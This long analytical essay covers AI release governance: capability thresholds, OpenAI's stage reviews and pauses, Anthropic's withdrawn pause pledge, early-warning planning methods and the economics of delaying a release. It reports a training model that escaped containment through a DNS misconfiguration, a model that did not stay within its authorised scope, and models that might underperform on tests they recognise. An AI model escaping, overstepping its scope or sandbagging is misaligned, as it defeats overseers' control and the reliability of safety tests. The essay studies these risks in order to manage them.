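An ordinary threshold rule requires a developer to add safeguards once it has evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas the stricter "cannot rule out" rule requires them unless the developer has good evidence that the model is not. METR's template includes the stricter rule, and OpenAI has used it repeatedly, including for biology in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks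 down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then applied the rule to Astra, pausing any work on the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as Critical.

The main advantage is that the developer can protect the model before finishing its analysis. In the first row of the margin table, removing the month of analysis would save 1.25 points. The rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for stronger tests, because it has to add safeguards whenever it can't show the model is safe. If it had to add them only when a test proved danger, weak tests would make its work easier.

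But this rule can make thresholds uninformative. Once models outgrow the available tests, the developer can't rule out a crossing for any new model, so every new model gets the same label, "we cannot rule it out." That label could apply both to a model with a 3% chance of having crossed the threshold and to one with a 60% chance. Outsiders couldn't tell from the label whether anything had changed, and staff might start to treat the warning as routine.

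The rule is also hard to apply when the prescribed response is to halt work. Unnecessary safeguards cost money, but a developer that stopped work whenever it couldn't rule out Critical might never restart. It would therefore be tempted to accept weak evidence that it hadn't crossed the threshold. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by pausing only the work that didn't meet its security requirements.

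Publishing a probability alongside the label would preserve much of the information. A developer could also say in advance how low the probability must be before it considers a crossing ruled out. If the limit were 1%, a test as accurate as the one in the table could clear a model whose estimated chance of having crossed was 1% before the test, but not one whose chance was 10%.

### OpenAI's stage reviews and pauses

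On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a system in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. At each stage, staff assess whether the safeguards as a whole are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it no longer gives frontier models live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

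These reviews come just before lock-in points, when a warning is most useful, and a model doesn't move to the next stage until it passes. But a capability jump can also occur between reviews, so the developer still needs to test regularly within each stage. The decisions could also be more independent. OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee *may* review or oversee them, and it gives no outsider a veto.

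OpenAI has shown it is willing to stop work. In August it paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Free Press Journal reports that many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Even when no work is paused, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

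The September pause followed a containment failure. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer that only has to stop a model can therefore respond in under a minute.

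OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In November, the company gave this decision as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A capability threshold was only part of the reason for the August pause, along with the Hugging Face attack. The September pause began with an escape, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved. A company that watched only for dangerous abilities could have missed the problems behind the September pause and the shelved release.

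### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In October 2024, Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped the unconditional form of that pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

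MarketNews, a Russian site that summarised and reposted the announcement, lists three reasons Anthropic gave: capability thresholds had turned out vaguer than it expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a company could hardly meet the requirements for the most dangerous models alone. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* adds that the new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry.

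*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously accepted the change. It argued that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also valued the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

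OpenAI's commitments have a competitive exception too. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

A developer that drops a firm pledge to pause needs a larger safety margin. If a developer stops training when a model reaches the alert level, its models don't improve while staff analyse the result and build safeguards. With growth of 15 points a year, tests every three months and a possible step of 4 points, that developer needs a margin of 7.75 points, while one that may continue training needs 11.5. If the growth rate doubles, the margins rise to 11.5 and 19 points, respectively. A company that drops an unconditional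 pledge to pause should therefore set its alert levels lower or prepare its safeguards earlier.

Anthropic has slowed down in practice, for example by delaying the pretraining of its next model. Amodei still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages other companies both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety practices, which he considers "woefully inadequate".

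Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the author believes there was some delay. The author is more sceptical of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, because it exempts safety and security work and Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

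Tech Trenches also cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and lost much of its lead over competitors as a result. That is better evidence of restraint than a policy document, but it concerns the model's release. It doesn't show what Anthropic checked before its own staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, or whether a bad result would have prevented that use.

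## Weak signals and testing a plan's assumptions

A capability threshold helps only with dangers that a developer has already named and can measure. A release plan also depends on assumptions that nobody tests directly, such as how fast the next model will improve and whether the safety team will have time to respond. Business and military planners have worked for decades on how to check such assumptions, often after a damaging surprise, but they did not design their methods for AI. The management scholar Rita McGrath discusses AI, but as a tool for company planning tasks such as monitoring signals or simulating scenarios, so the examples about AI developers below are invented.

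### Responding before a signal is clear

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. Critics had blamed several corporate crises in the 1950s and 1960s on the lack of such systems. But formal planning needs detailed information, and by the time a threat is clear enough to plan for, the company may have too little time left to respond.

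A weak signal is early, imprecise evidence of a threat or an opportunity. At first, managers may only sense that something is changing. Later they can say where the threat comes from, then describe it, and finally estimate what a response would achieve. Ansoff proposed strengthening the response as this knowledge improves, from awareness to flexibility to direct action. A company can direct each type of response at its environment or at itself, which gives six strategies.

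| What the AI developer knows | Response | Outside the company | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score looks odd | Watch | Ask outside testers whether they have seen anything similar | Repeat the test with new questions |
| Related scores are rising too | Prepare | Keep a fixed launch date out of contracts | Train more people to build safeguards |
| The model can do a named dangerous task | Act | Postpone the release | Restrict staff access and install the safeguards |

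Watching a signal takes few resources, so the developer can do it even for many signals that turn out to be false. Preparing probably saves the most time, because training staff or changing contracts can take months. Preparing also helps with threats the developer can't yet describe, since trained staff and a flexible launch date are useful whatever the model can do.

Ansoff (1980) also compared periodic planning with systems that deal with important trends and events as soon as they appear. If a developer reviews its safety plans once a quarter, a new signal will wait an average of about six and a half weeks for the next review, which is longer than some safeguards take to build.

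### Working backwards from a turning point

Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, coined the term "strategic inflection point" for a change ten times as significant as those a business normally faces. *How businesses can see big changes coming ahead of time* (McGrath, 2020) describes it as a change in the assumptions a business takes for granted. It can feel sudden but usually builds slowly. McGrath's examples include shop chains whose executives refused to believe how many people would start buying online.

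An inflection point can occur without a capability jump. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts its next model's scores, but its security plan depends on people reading all the code the company uses. If the model writes more code than people can read, the plan fails despite the accurate forecast. Conversely, a model may score higher than expected without undermining any part of the plan.

*Transient advantage isn’t going away* (McGrath, 2024) recommends detecting an inflection point early by naming a "time zero" event that would show it had arrived, then working backwards to leading indicators. An AI developer might choose the first time a model breaks into a well-defended network without human help. Before that, a model would probably complete the attack with a few hints. Earlier still, it would complete the stages separately, and before that it would find flaws in unfamiliar software.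 The developer can build a test for each of these abilities.

An indicator is useful only if it appears early enough to act on. If safeguards take six weeks to build, and models go from needing hints to working alone in four weeks, the developer has to start building before models reach the hint stage, when they can complete the stages only separately. The model might also reach time zero by another route, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password. McGrath says AI makes monitoring such indicators trivial, but she has a commercial interest in that claim because her firm uses AI to build early-warning systems for clients. Choosing the right indicators is still difficult.

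McGrath also favours small early investments that a company can expand once it knows more. Nike introduced a clumsy running monitor in 1987 and dropped it two years later. By 2004 its engineers had noticed that most runners on the company's campus were wearing iPods, and Nike later developed a product with Apple. The BBC, by contrast, put £98.4 million into a single digital project that failed. McGrath picked these cases knowing how they had ended, and she acknowledges that a large, late investment sometimes works, as it did for Adobe. For an AI developer, a small early investment might be a prototype of a safeguard that no current model needs.

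### Why true signals get lost

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) examined why a country with so many warnings was so unprepared. She used "signal" for a sign that points to the coming event and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory signs around it.

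The evidence was scattered across several government agencies, and nobody at the centre had combined it. According to the publisher's summary of Wohlstetter's book, some of it got lost among signs that Japan would advance south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of the other evidence, and secrecy rules kept some from being passed on.

An AI company could lose a warning in the same way. Suppose the pretraining team notices an unusually low loss, a tester gets one odd score and a security engineer sees the model probing its network. Suppose also that the chance of a jump was 10% beforehand, and that each observation is three times as likely if a jump has occurred than if it hasn't. One observation raises the chance to 25%, which each team might reasonably ignore. All three together raise it to 75% if they are independent, but the teams won't know this if confidentiality rules stop them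 from sharing what they saw.

The economist Thomas Schelling described more ways to miss a warning in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book (quoted at length in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). An alarm may have gone off so often that somebody disconnected it, or a watchman may hesitate to wake a superior who will be angry with him. Schelling also thought planners tend to treat unfamiliar events as improbable. He worried less about people reading signals badly than about "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely."

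Even a clear warning is useless if the person who receives it won't act. Betts (1982) notes in *Surprise Attack* that Stalin had abundant warning of Germany's plans to invade in 1941. He believed he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that Germany might find provocative. An AI company's managers might likewise put off visible preparations that would delay a release, because the delay would alarm investors.

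The comparison with war is limited because a developer can repeat a test on the same checkpoint as often as it likes, whereas an intelligence agency can't rerun the week before an attack by an enemy that hides its plans. Repeating the test removes much of the noise, unless the model recognises the test and performs below its real ability.

In a later paper, which SKMurphy also quotes, Wohlstetter called the problem of warning "inseparable from the problem of decision." She recommended making assumptions more explicit and preparing a range of responses suited to ambiguous information. RAND, the research organisation where she had worked, later turned similar ideas into a planning method.

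### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. Planners usually extrapolated current trends to predict the most likely future, then planned for it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, consider this reasonable when that future is about 50% likely or more. In very uncertain times, even the most likely future is much less likely than that, so they start from an existing plan and look for what could make it fail. The method has five steps.

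**Planners list the important assumptions.** An assumption is a claim about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if the plan would have to change significantly were the claim false. Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. The most dangerous assumptions are often unstated. To find them, planners ask what would have to be true for each choice in the plan to be right. RAND found 15 explicit assumptions in the Army's proposed doctrine and eight implicit ones, including that America's long-range weapons would remain effective.

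Planners should identify the plan's vulnerable assumptions, which are those that a plausible event could make fail within the period the plan covers. They should ask what could happen, because people who ask what will happen tend to settle on a single best guess. In an exercise for the Army, RAND told experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to guess the Army's new role. Before guessing, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions revealed which changes they thought might matter. Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 completed all three rounds.

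An AI developer could ask its staff to imagine that it is release day and they have to decide whether to go ahead. Somebody might ask whether a better harness had appeared since the last test, or whether the model had helped to write its own safety tests. If the release plan doesn't address these possibilities, it contains an unstated assumption.

Planners need to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Each signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Planners also need to decide who will monitor it, which may be an organisation other than their own.

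Dewar and colleagues take an example from the planner Peter Schwartz about the oil company Shell. Before building an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, Shell considered what would happen if the Soviet Union opened up and sold Europe cheap gas. Its planners listed politicians and economists who might lead such reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev. When Gorbachev brought one of the listed economists to Moscow as his chief adviser in 1985, Shell could recognise the appointment as a signpost. Schwartz had worked on Shell's scenarios himself, so his account is not independent.

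Planners choose **shaping actions**, which the organisation takes now to influence whether an assumption holds. Shell feared that oil prices would fall, so it began research on a cleaner petrol that it could sell at a higher price.

**Hedging actions** prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. In Dewar's example, someone needs an unreliable car for a dinner date. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge. To find hedges, planners imagine that the assumption has failed and ask what they would wish they had done. Shell, for example, avoided paying high prices for new oil fields, and after prices fell it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier.

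An organisation can't take every action immediately. Dewar and colleagues therefore ask whether there will be a warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough to complete the action. If so, the action can wait for the signpost. If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if the organisation could complete it quickly enough after the failure. Actions that can't wait become candidates to take now.

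### An example with owners and dates

Suppose a developer trains a model from 1 March to 10 May, gives its staff access on 17 May and plans a general release for 21 June. The plan assumes that capability will keep growing at its recent rate until release. If it grows faster, the model will need additional safeguards that take 42 days to build, and the plan sets aside no time for them. The assumption is therefore important, and it is also vulnerable because cleaner data, more effective reinforcement learning or a better harness could each speed up capability growth before 21 June.

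| Part of the plan | Choice | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Capability grows at its recent rate until release | Chief scientist, who records the forecast | 22 February |
| Signpost | Two successive checkpoints score above the forecast interval | Head of evaluations | Results three days after each checkpoint, from 18 March |
| Shaping action | Smaller training increments: five two-week stages instead of two of five weeks | Head of training, though the head of security can stop the run | From 1 March |
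| Hedge | Six trained testers reserved for extra work | Head of testing | 29 March to 21 June |
| Hedge | Movable launch date, anywhere from 21 June to 19 July | Head of product | In customer contracts by 20 March |

Shorter training stages limit how far the model can develop before anyone knows its abilities. If testing takes three days, the run can continue for at most 17 days beyond the last checkpoint with a known score when stages last two weeks, and 38 days when they last five. Shorter stages make the assumption safer only if the head of security is willing to stop the run.

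The chief scientist gives an 80% interval for each checkpoint, and the scores come in as follows.

| Checkpoint | Forecast interval | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 128 to 134 | 133 |
| 29 March | 138 to 144 | 145 |
| 12 April | 144 to 150 | 153 |

If the forecast is sound, each score has a 10% chance of being above the interval. A developer that raised an alarm after a single high score would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm over five checkpoints. Requiring two high scores in a row reduces this to about 4%, if new questions in each test keep the errors independent.

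Waiting for the second high score delays the safeguards, however. The signpost triggers on 15 April, when the results for 12 April arrive, and the safeguards will be ready on 27 May. That is well before the general release but ten days after staff are due to get access, so the developer has to postpone internal deployment. If it had started work on the safeguards after the first high score, they would have been ready on 13 May, four days before internal deployment. A compromise based on Ansoff's approach would be to put the reserved testers to work and design the safeguards after the first high score, then start building them if the second score is high too.

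The timing questions show that the developer has to arrange its hedges before the signpost triggers. The earliest it could trigger is 1 April, 81 days before the general release. If training new testers takes three months, the developer has to reserve trained ones in advance. The latest it could trigger is 13 May, which leaves 39 days for work that takes 42. The launch date therefore has to be movable, and the developer must secure this before customers sign their contracts.

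These checkpoint scores can't reveal a better harness that appears after training ends, so the developer needs another signpost, such as a new harness that raises an older model's score by at least five points. The head of evaluations could check for one on the first of each month.

A hedge can also weaken a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack that standing firm would have prevented. In the example, the training team may be less willing to pause if everyone knows the launch date can move, which is a good reason to let the head of security stop the run.

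### Do these methods improve decisions?

Wohlstetter recognised that signals look much clearer after the event. She compared historians to people who read the last page of a detective story first and then find the clues easy to spot. Historians remember the true signals and forget the noise. A developer can reduce this problem by writing down its signposts in advance and recording each time one triggers, including false alarms.

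*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* revisits Pearl Harbor with a mathematical model of the decision to warn. In the model, an analyst updates the probabilities of several scenarios as signals arrive, then decides whether to alert a superior or wait for more information. This focuses attention on what the analyst could have known at the time, and on the consequences of false alarms as well as missed attacks. But anyone who sets the starting probabilities today already knows the attack happened.

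Many organisations notice a signal and then misjudge its importance. *Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023) gives the examples of Kodak, which saw the shift to digital photography, and Xerox, which saw the rise of the graphical interface. The paper argues that discussion alone rarely solves this problem, because people fit new information to what they already believe, and it recommends small experiments to make a weak signal clearer. An AI tester who gets an odd score would learn more from a day spent giving the checkpoint better tools than from a meeting about the original result.

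Shankar and colleagues studied 139 trial projects between start-ups and a German mobility company, and interviewed 15 executives. About 15 innovations from these projects ended up in the company's products, services or processes. The trials also usefully identified technologies that led nowhere. But the study didn't compare these projects with similar ideas that the company assessed without a trial, so it can't show that the trials led to better decisions. Research on weak signals has a more basic problem. *Revisiting Ansoff’s weak signals*, a systematic review, found that researchers define the term in various ways and have done too little work on how to analyse such signals.

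Lists of indicators also omit whatever their authors did not imagine. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* observes that managers usually scan familiar sources, while signs of major change often come from elsewhere. IBM failed to anticipate personal computers, and three large lighting companies were slow to see the full impact of LEDs.

Dewar accepts that planners can't foresee every failure. As a partial remedy, he suggests showing outsiders the list of assumptions and telling them it contains everything the planners could think of, which encourages the outsiders to add what is missing. Choosing signposts that respond to many causes also helps. In the example, two high scores would reveal unexpectedly fast growth even if nobody had guessed the cause, but they would not reveal an ability that no test covers.

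There is little evidence that assumption-based planning leads to better decisions. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. Dewar later described a manufacturer whose plans in 2000 seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. His team pointed out that this assumption was vulnerable, and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

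Dewar helped to invent the method and chose the case himself. As a better test, Dewar and colleagues suggest that a single plan could be informative if a competing plan ran in parallel. A developer with several product teams could assign the method to half of them at random and count how often each group discovered a failed assumption before the next lock-in point. With only a few releases a year, a clear answer would take a long time.

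## Deciding whether to wait

A developer that has good reason to doubt its release plan still has to decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Economists worked out the theory of such decisions in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing.

Option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result should count it. Analysts commonly left it out by replacing an uncertain future benefit with its average and then deciding as if nobody would learn anything later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, including himself, did this. Two earlier papers corrected the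 mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, which generally justifies restricting it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem with a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

### A worked example

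Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 60 if it has a dangerous ability, counting the effects on everyone. The chance that it has the ability is 10%. On average, releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

A developer that considered only releasing now or never would release it. But suppose a perfect test will be ready in two months, and a newer model will replace this one in ten. Waiting then costs a fifth of the benefit, which falls to 8, but the developer releases the model only if it is safe. Waiting is worth

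0.9 × 8 = 7.2

If the developer waited two months and learned nothing, releasing the model would be worth only 1.2 instead of 7.2. The information is therefore worth 6, which is the option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a kind of tax on the irreversible choice. An analyst who has ignored later information should deduct 6 from the value of releasing now (3 − 6 = −3) and compare the result with 1.2. Waiting is better by 4.2, the same as the difference between 7.2 and 3. An analyst who has already compared 7.2 with 3 should not also deduct 6, because that would count the information twice.

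Real tests miss some dangerous models. If the test catches 80% of them and never gives a false alarm, there is still a 2% chance that the developer releases a dangerous model. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − 0.02 × 60 = 6, which is still twice as much as releasing now.

Releasing now becomes the better choice if the developer can withdraw the model quickly enough to limit the loss to 10. It is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is more than waiting is worth, even for the perfect test.

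In general, if the test gives no false alarms, waiting is better when

p × s × L > (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models the test detects, L is the loss from releasing one, and d is the benefit lost to the delay. The left side is the expected harm the test prevents, and the right side is the expected loss to users of a safe model.

### When waiting is worthwhile

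Waiting is worthwhile only if the release is hard to undo. In the example, waiting for the perfect test stops being worthwhile once the developer can keep the loss below 18. But irreversibility alone does not make waiting worthwhile. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's view that it only reduces an action's benefits, which the decision-maker must still weigh against the costs.

Useful information must also arrive during the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that waiting has no benefit if it can't resolve the uncertainty. In the example, a test that caught less than 30% of dangerous models would not justify waiting two months. Postponing a release without planning any new tests is worse, since it has the downsides of delay and teaches the developer almost nothing.

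Finally, the delay must not forfeit too much. Waiting for the perfect test would be worthwhile only if the delay forfeited no more than two thirds of the benefit.

Although developers can always learn more about a model, this argument doesn't justify waiting forever, because each good result makes the next delay less valuable. Once the 80% test has found nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.2%. Waiting another two months for even a perfect test would then prevent an expected loss of 1.3 but forgo 2.0 in benefits, so the developer should release the model.

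### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technologies. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. An AI developer has the most control before training starts, when it has only forecasts. The developer knows far more once millions of people use the model, but by then their businesses may depend on it.

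*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but often manageable. The pollution from a new machine may be predictable from familiar chemistry. Civil aviation is complex, but a limited number of competent organisations run it and have built in several layers of protection. The article finds risks harder to manage when they come from broad, loosely defined capabilities, and general-purpose AI models have capabilities of this kind. It also notes that regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before cleaning them up. That approach works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor permanent.

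Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of his suggestions, including keeping options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. An AI developer could keep the previous model running so customers can return to it, avoid contracts that promise uninterrupted access, and keep the weights private. In the worked example, measures that cut the loss from 60 to 10 raise the value of releasing now by 5, more than the 4.2 gained by waiting for a perfect test.

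### Learning from use

The worked example assumes that the developer learns by testing while the public waits. Fisher and Hanemann point out that sometimes only the project itself provides the information. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. This strengthens the case for doing some of the project, but how much depends on how quickly the information arrives. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest.

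In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that regulators can often learn about AI's harms only from real use, in which case faster adoption generally reveals them sooner and lets people react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead find that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually while it learns about the risks, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption.

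Which argument applies depends on the harm. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer network, without first exposing the public to the danger. Laboratory tests can't show how schools will change over two years, and neither would a two-month delay. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* presents Gans's argument for small experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage, so he does not favour unrestricted release. A staged release is one such experiment.

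### A staged release with triggers

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. Because each step seems small, the developer may be tempted to keep expanding access whatever happens. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to guard against this, developed for long-term problems such as managing water in the Rhine delta.

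Planners first estimate when each possible action would stop meeting its goals. They then draw the routes from one action to the next, like a metro map, to see which early choices would rule out later ones. In one illustrative map, the current policy fails after four years. One replacement lasts only about five more years, while two others last the full century in every scenario. The plan also includes triggers, the signpost values at which planners will take an action they have already chosen.

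The table applies this to an invented release.

| Stage | Expand if | Trigger for switching plans | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vetted organisations | Four weeks pass without a trigger | Any user gets the model to complete the dangerous task | Cut off access the same day and retest |
| Customers with a daily cap | Four more weeks pass without a trigger | More than one harmful request in 100,000 gets past the filters | Return to the vetted group until the filters improve |
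| General release on the developer's servers | No further stage, as the weights stay private | A new harness lifts the score above the alert level | Restore the daily cap until new safeguards are ready |

The conditions for expanding matter as much as those for retreating, because customers and investors can't plan around a delay with no stated end. Gans (2024), an earlier version of Gans's paper, cites a study of how legal uncertainty can deter innovation, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended.

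Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated their method on the Rhine delta but did not compare its results with those of a rival plan. Their planners can work with rough dates, such as a policy failing in 40 to 60 years, but an AI developer may have only hours to respond to a trigger. The developer should therefore decide beforehand who will cut off access, and should make sure the switch for doing so works.

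The worked example can show whether a limited release is worth adding after the 80% test. Suppose it costs another 0.3 in benefits, exposes the world to a tenth of the full loss and reveals half of the dangers the test missed. The whole plan is then worth

0.9 × 7.7 − 0.01 × 6 − 0.01 × 60 = 6.27

That is slightly better than the 6 from testing alone. The limited release is worthwhile only if it reveals at least a quarter of the dangers that testing missed, so the first users should include people who will try hard to find what the model can do.

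The calculation also assumes that a smaller release does less harm, which is wrong if a single user could cause a catastrophe. If the limited release risked the full loss of 60, the plan would be worth 5.73, less than testing alone.

### Competition and the costs of delay

A company may have commercial reasons to release a model that society would prefer it to hold back. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently when they ignore some of the social damage. Suppose the developer in the example receives the whole benefit but would pay for only 15 of the 60 in damage. For the company, releasing now is worth 7.5 and waiting only 7.2. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning, along with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Either measure could bring a company's interests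 closer to society's.

Competition also affects how much harm a delay prevents. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, much of the damage may happen anyway. In the example, waiting for the perfect test stops being worthwhile if the chance of this is above 70%. Every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and each has an incentive to overestimate the chance. A shared limit like the one Pachocki proposed would weaken the argument, because a developer that waited could expect its rivals to wait too.

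Users bear much of the harm from delay. When a customer switches to a competitor, the developer loses a sale, but society doesn't necessarily lose anything, since the customer still gets a model. Someone who would have used the model to find a treatment, and has no good alternative, loses more. The developer should therefore measure the harm of delay by what users would gain over the best model they already have, which may be much less than its own lost sales.

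Delaying the release of a model that can find software flaws leaves defenders without it. If attackers will soon have a similar model, each week of delay is a week defenders could have spent repairing their systems. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but a weak one for releasing the model to everyone at once, because attackers would get it on the same day. Early access becomes riskier as more organisations receive it. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking its access, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 organisations and 63% with 1,000.

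Delaying public release also does not address the lock-in points that come before it. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending money too soon but lets possibly irreversible warming continue. If a developer's staff use the model freely during the delay, the model may influence its successor. Suppose internal use of a dangerous model causes a fifth of the full loss. Waiting for the perfect test is then worth 6.0 instead of 7.2. If internal use could cause more than 70% of the full loss, waiting would be worth less than releasing now, but the sensible response would be to restrict internal use as well.

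### Inputs nobody can estimate well

The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others staying the same, for releasing now to be better than waiting for the perfect test.

| Input | Value in the example | Releasing now is better if it is | Why it is hard to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous ability | 10% | Below 3.2% | Nobody may have thought of the ability |
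| Loss if released | 60 | Below 18 | Severe harms are rare, so there is little experience to draw on |
| Share of dangers the test catches | 100% | Below 30% | Testers can measure it only for dangers they already know |
| Benefit lost to delay | 2 | Above 6.7 | Sales are fairly predictable, but benefits to users are less so |

These limits make the decision easier because the developer only needs to know whether the chance of danger is above roughly 3%, not whether it is 8% or 15%. But several modest errors can together reverse the answer. If the chance were 5% and the test caught half of the dangerous models, releasing now would be slightly better, although neither change alone would be enough.

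The size of the loss can also change the decision. If it were 600, waiting for the perfect test would be worthwhile even with a 0.33% chance of danger. If it were above 360, the developer should not release the model even after a clean result from the 80% test, because the expected loss from the 2% of cases where the test misses the danger would outweigh all the benefits. The developer would need a better test or a way to limit the damage.

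Ordinary questions of valuation may matter more than the option value of waiting. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value affected the decision much less than questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. For an AI release, the equivalent question is how much of the possible harm to outsiders the developer includes in its estimate of the loss.

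When advisers disagree about the chance of danger, the developer can compare how much it would lose by trusting the wrong one. Suppose one adviser says 1% and another says 10%. If 1% is right, waiting for the perfect test loses 1.4 compared with releasing now, but if 10% is right, releasing now loses 4.2 compared with waiting. A developer that found both estimates equally credible should wait, unless it could make the release much easier to undo.

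## Cyber capability in 2026: which warnings came before release

In 2026, AI models became good enough at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to decide whether to hold one back. Much of the best evidence about these models came out only after they had decided. A fair judgment of the warnings therefore depends on who knew each fact and when.

### The trend before April

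The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber ability in time horizons, much as METR does for software. Its self-contained tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. AISI reports the horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

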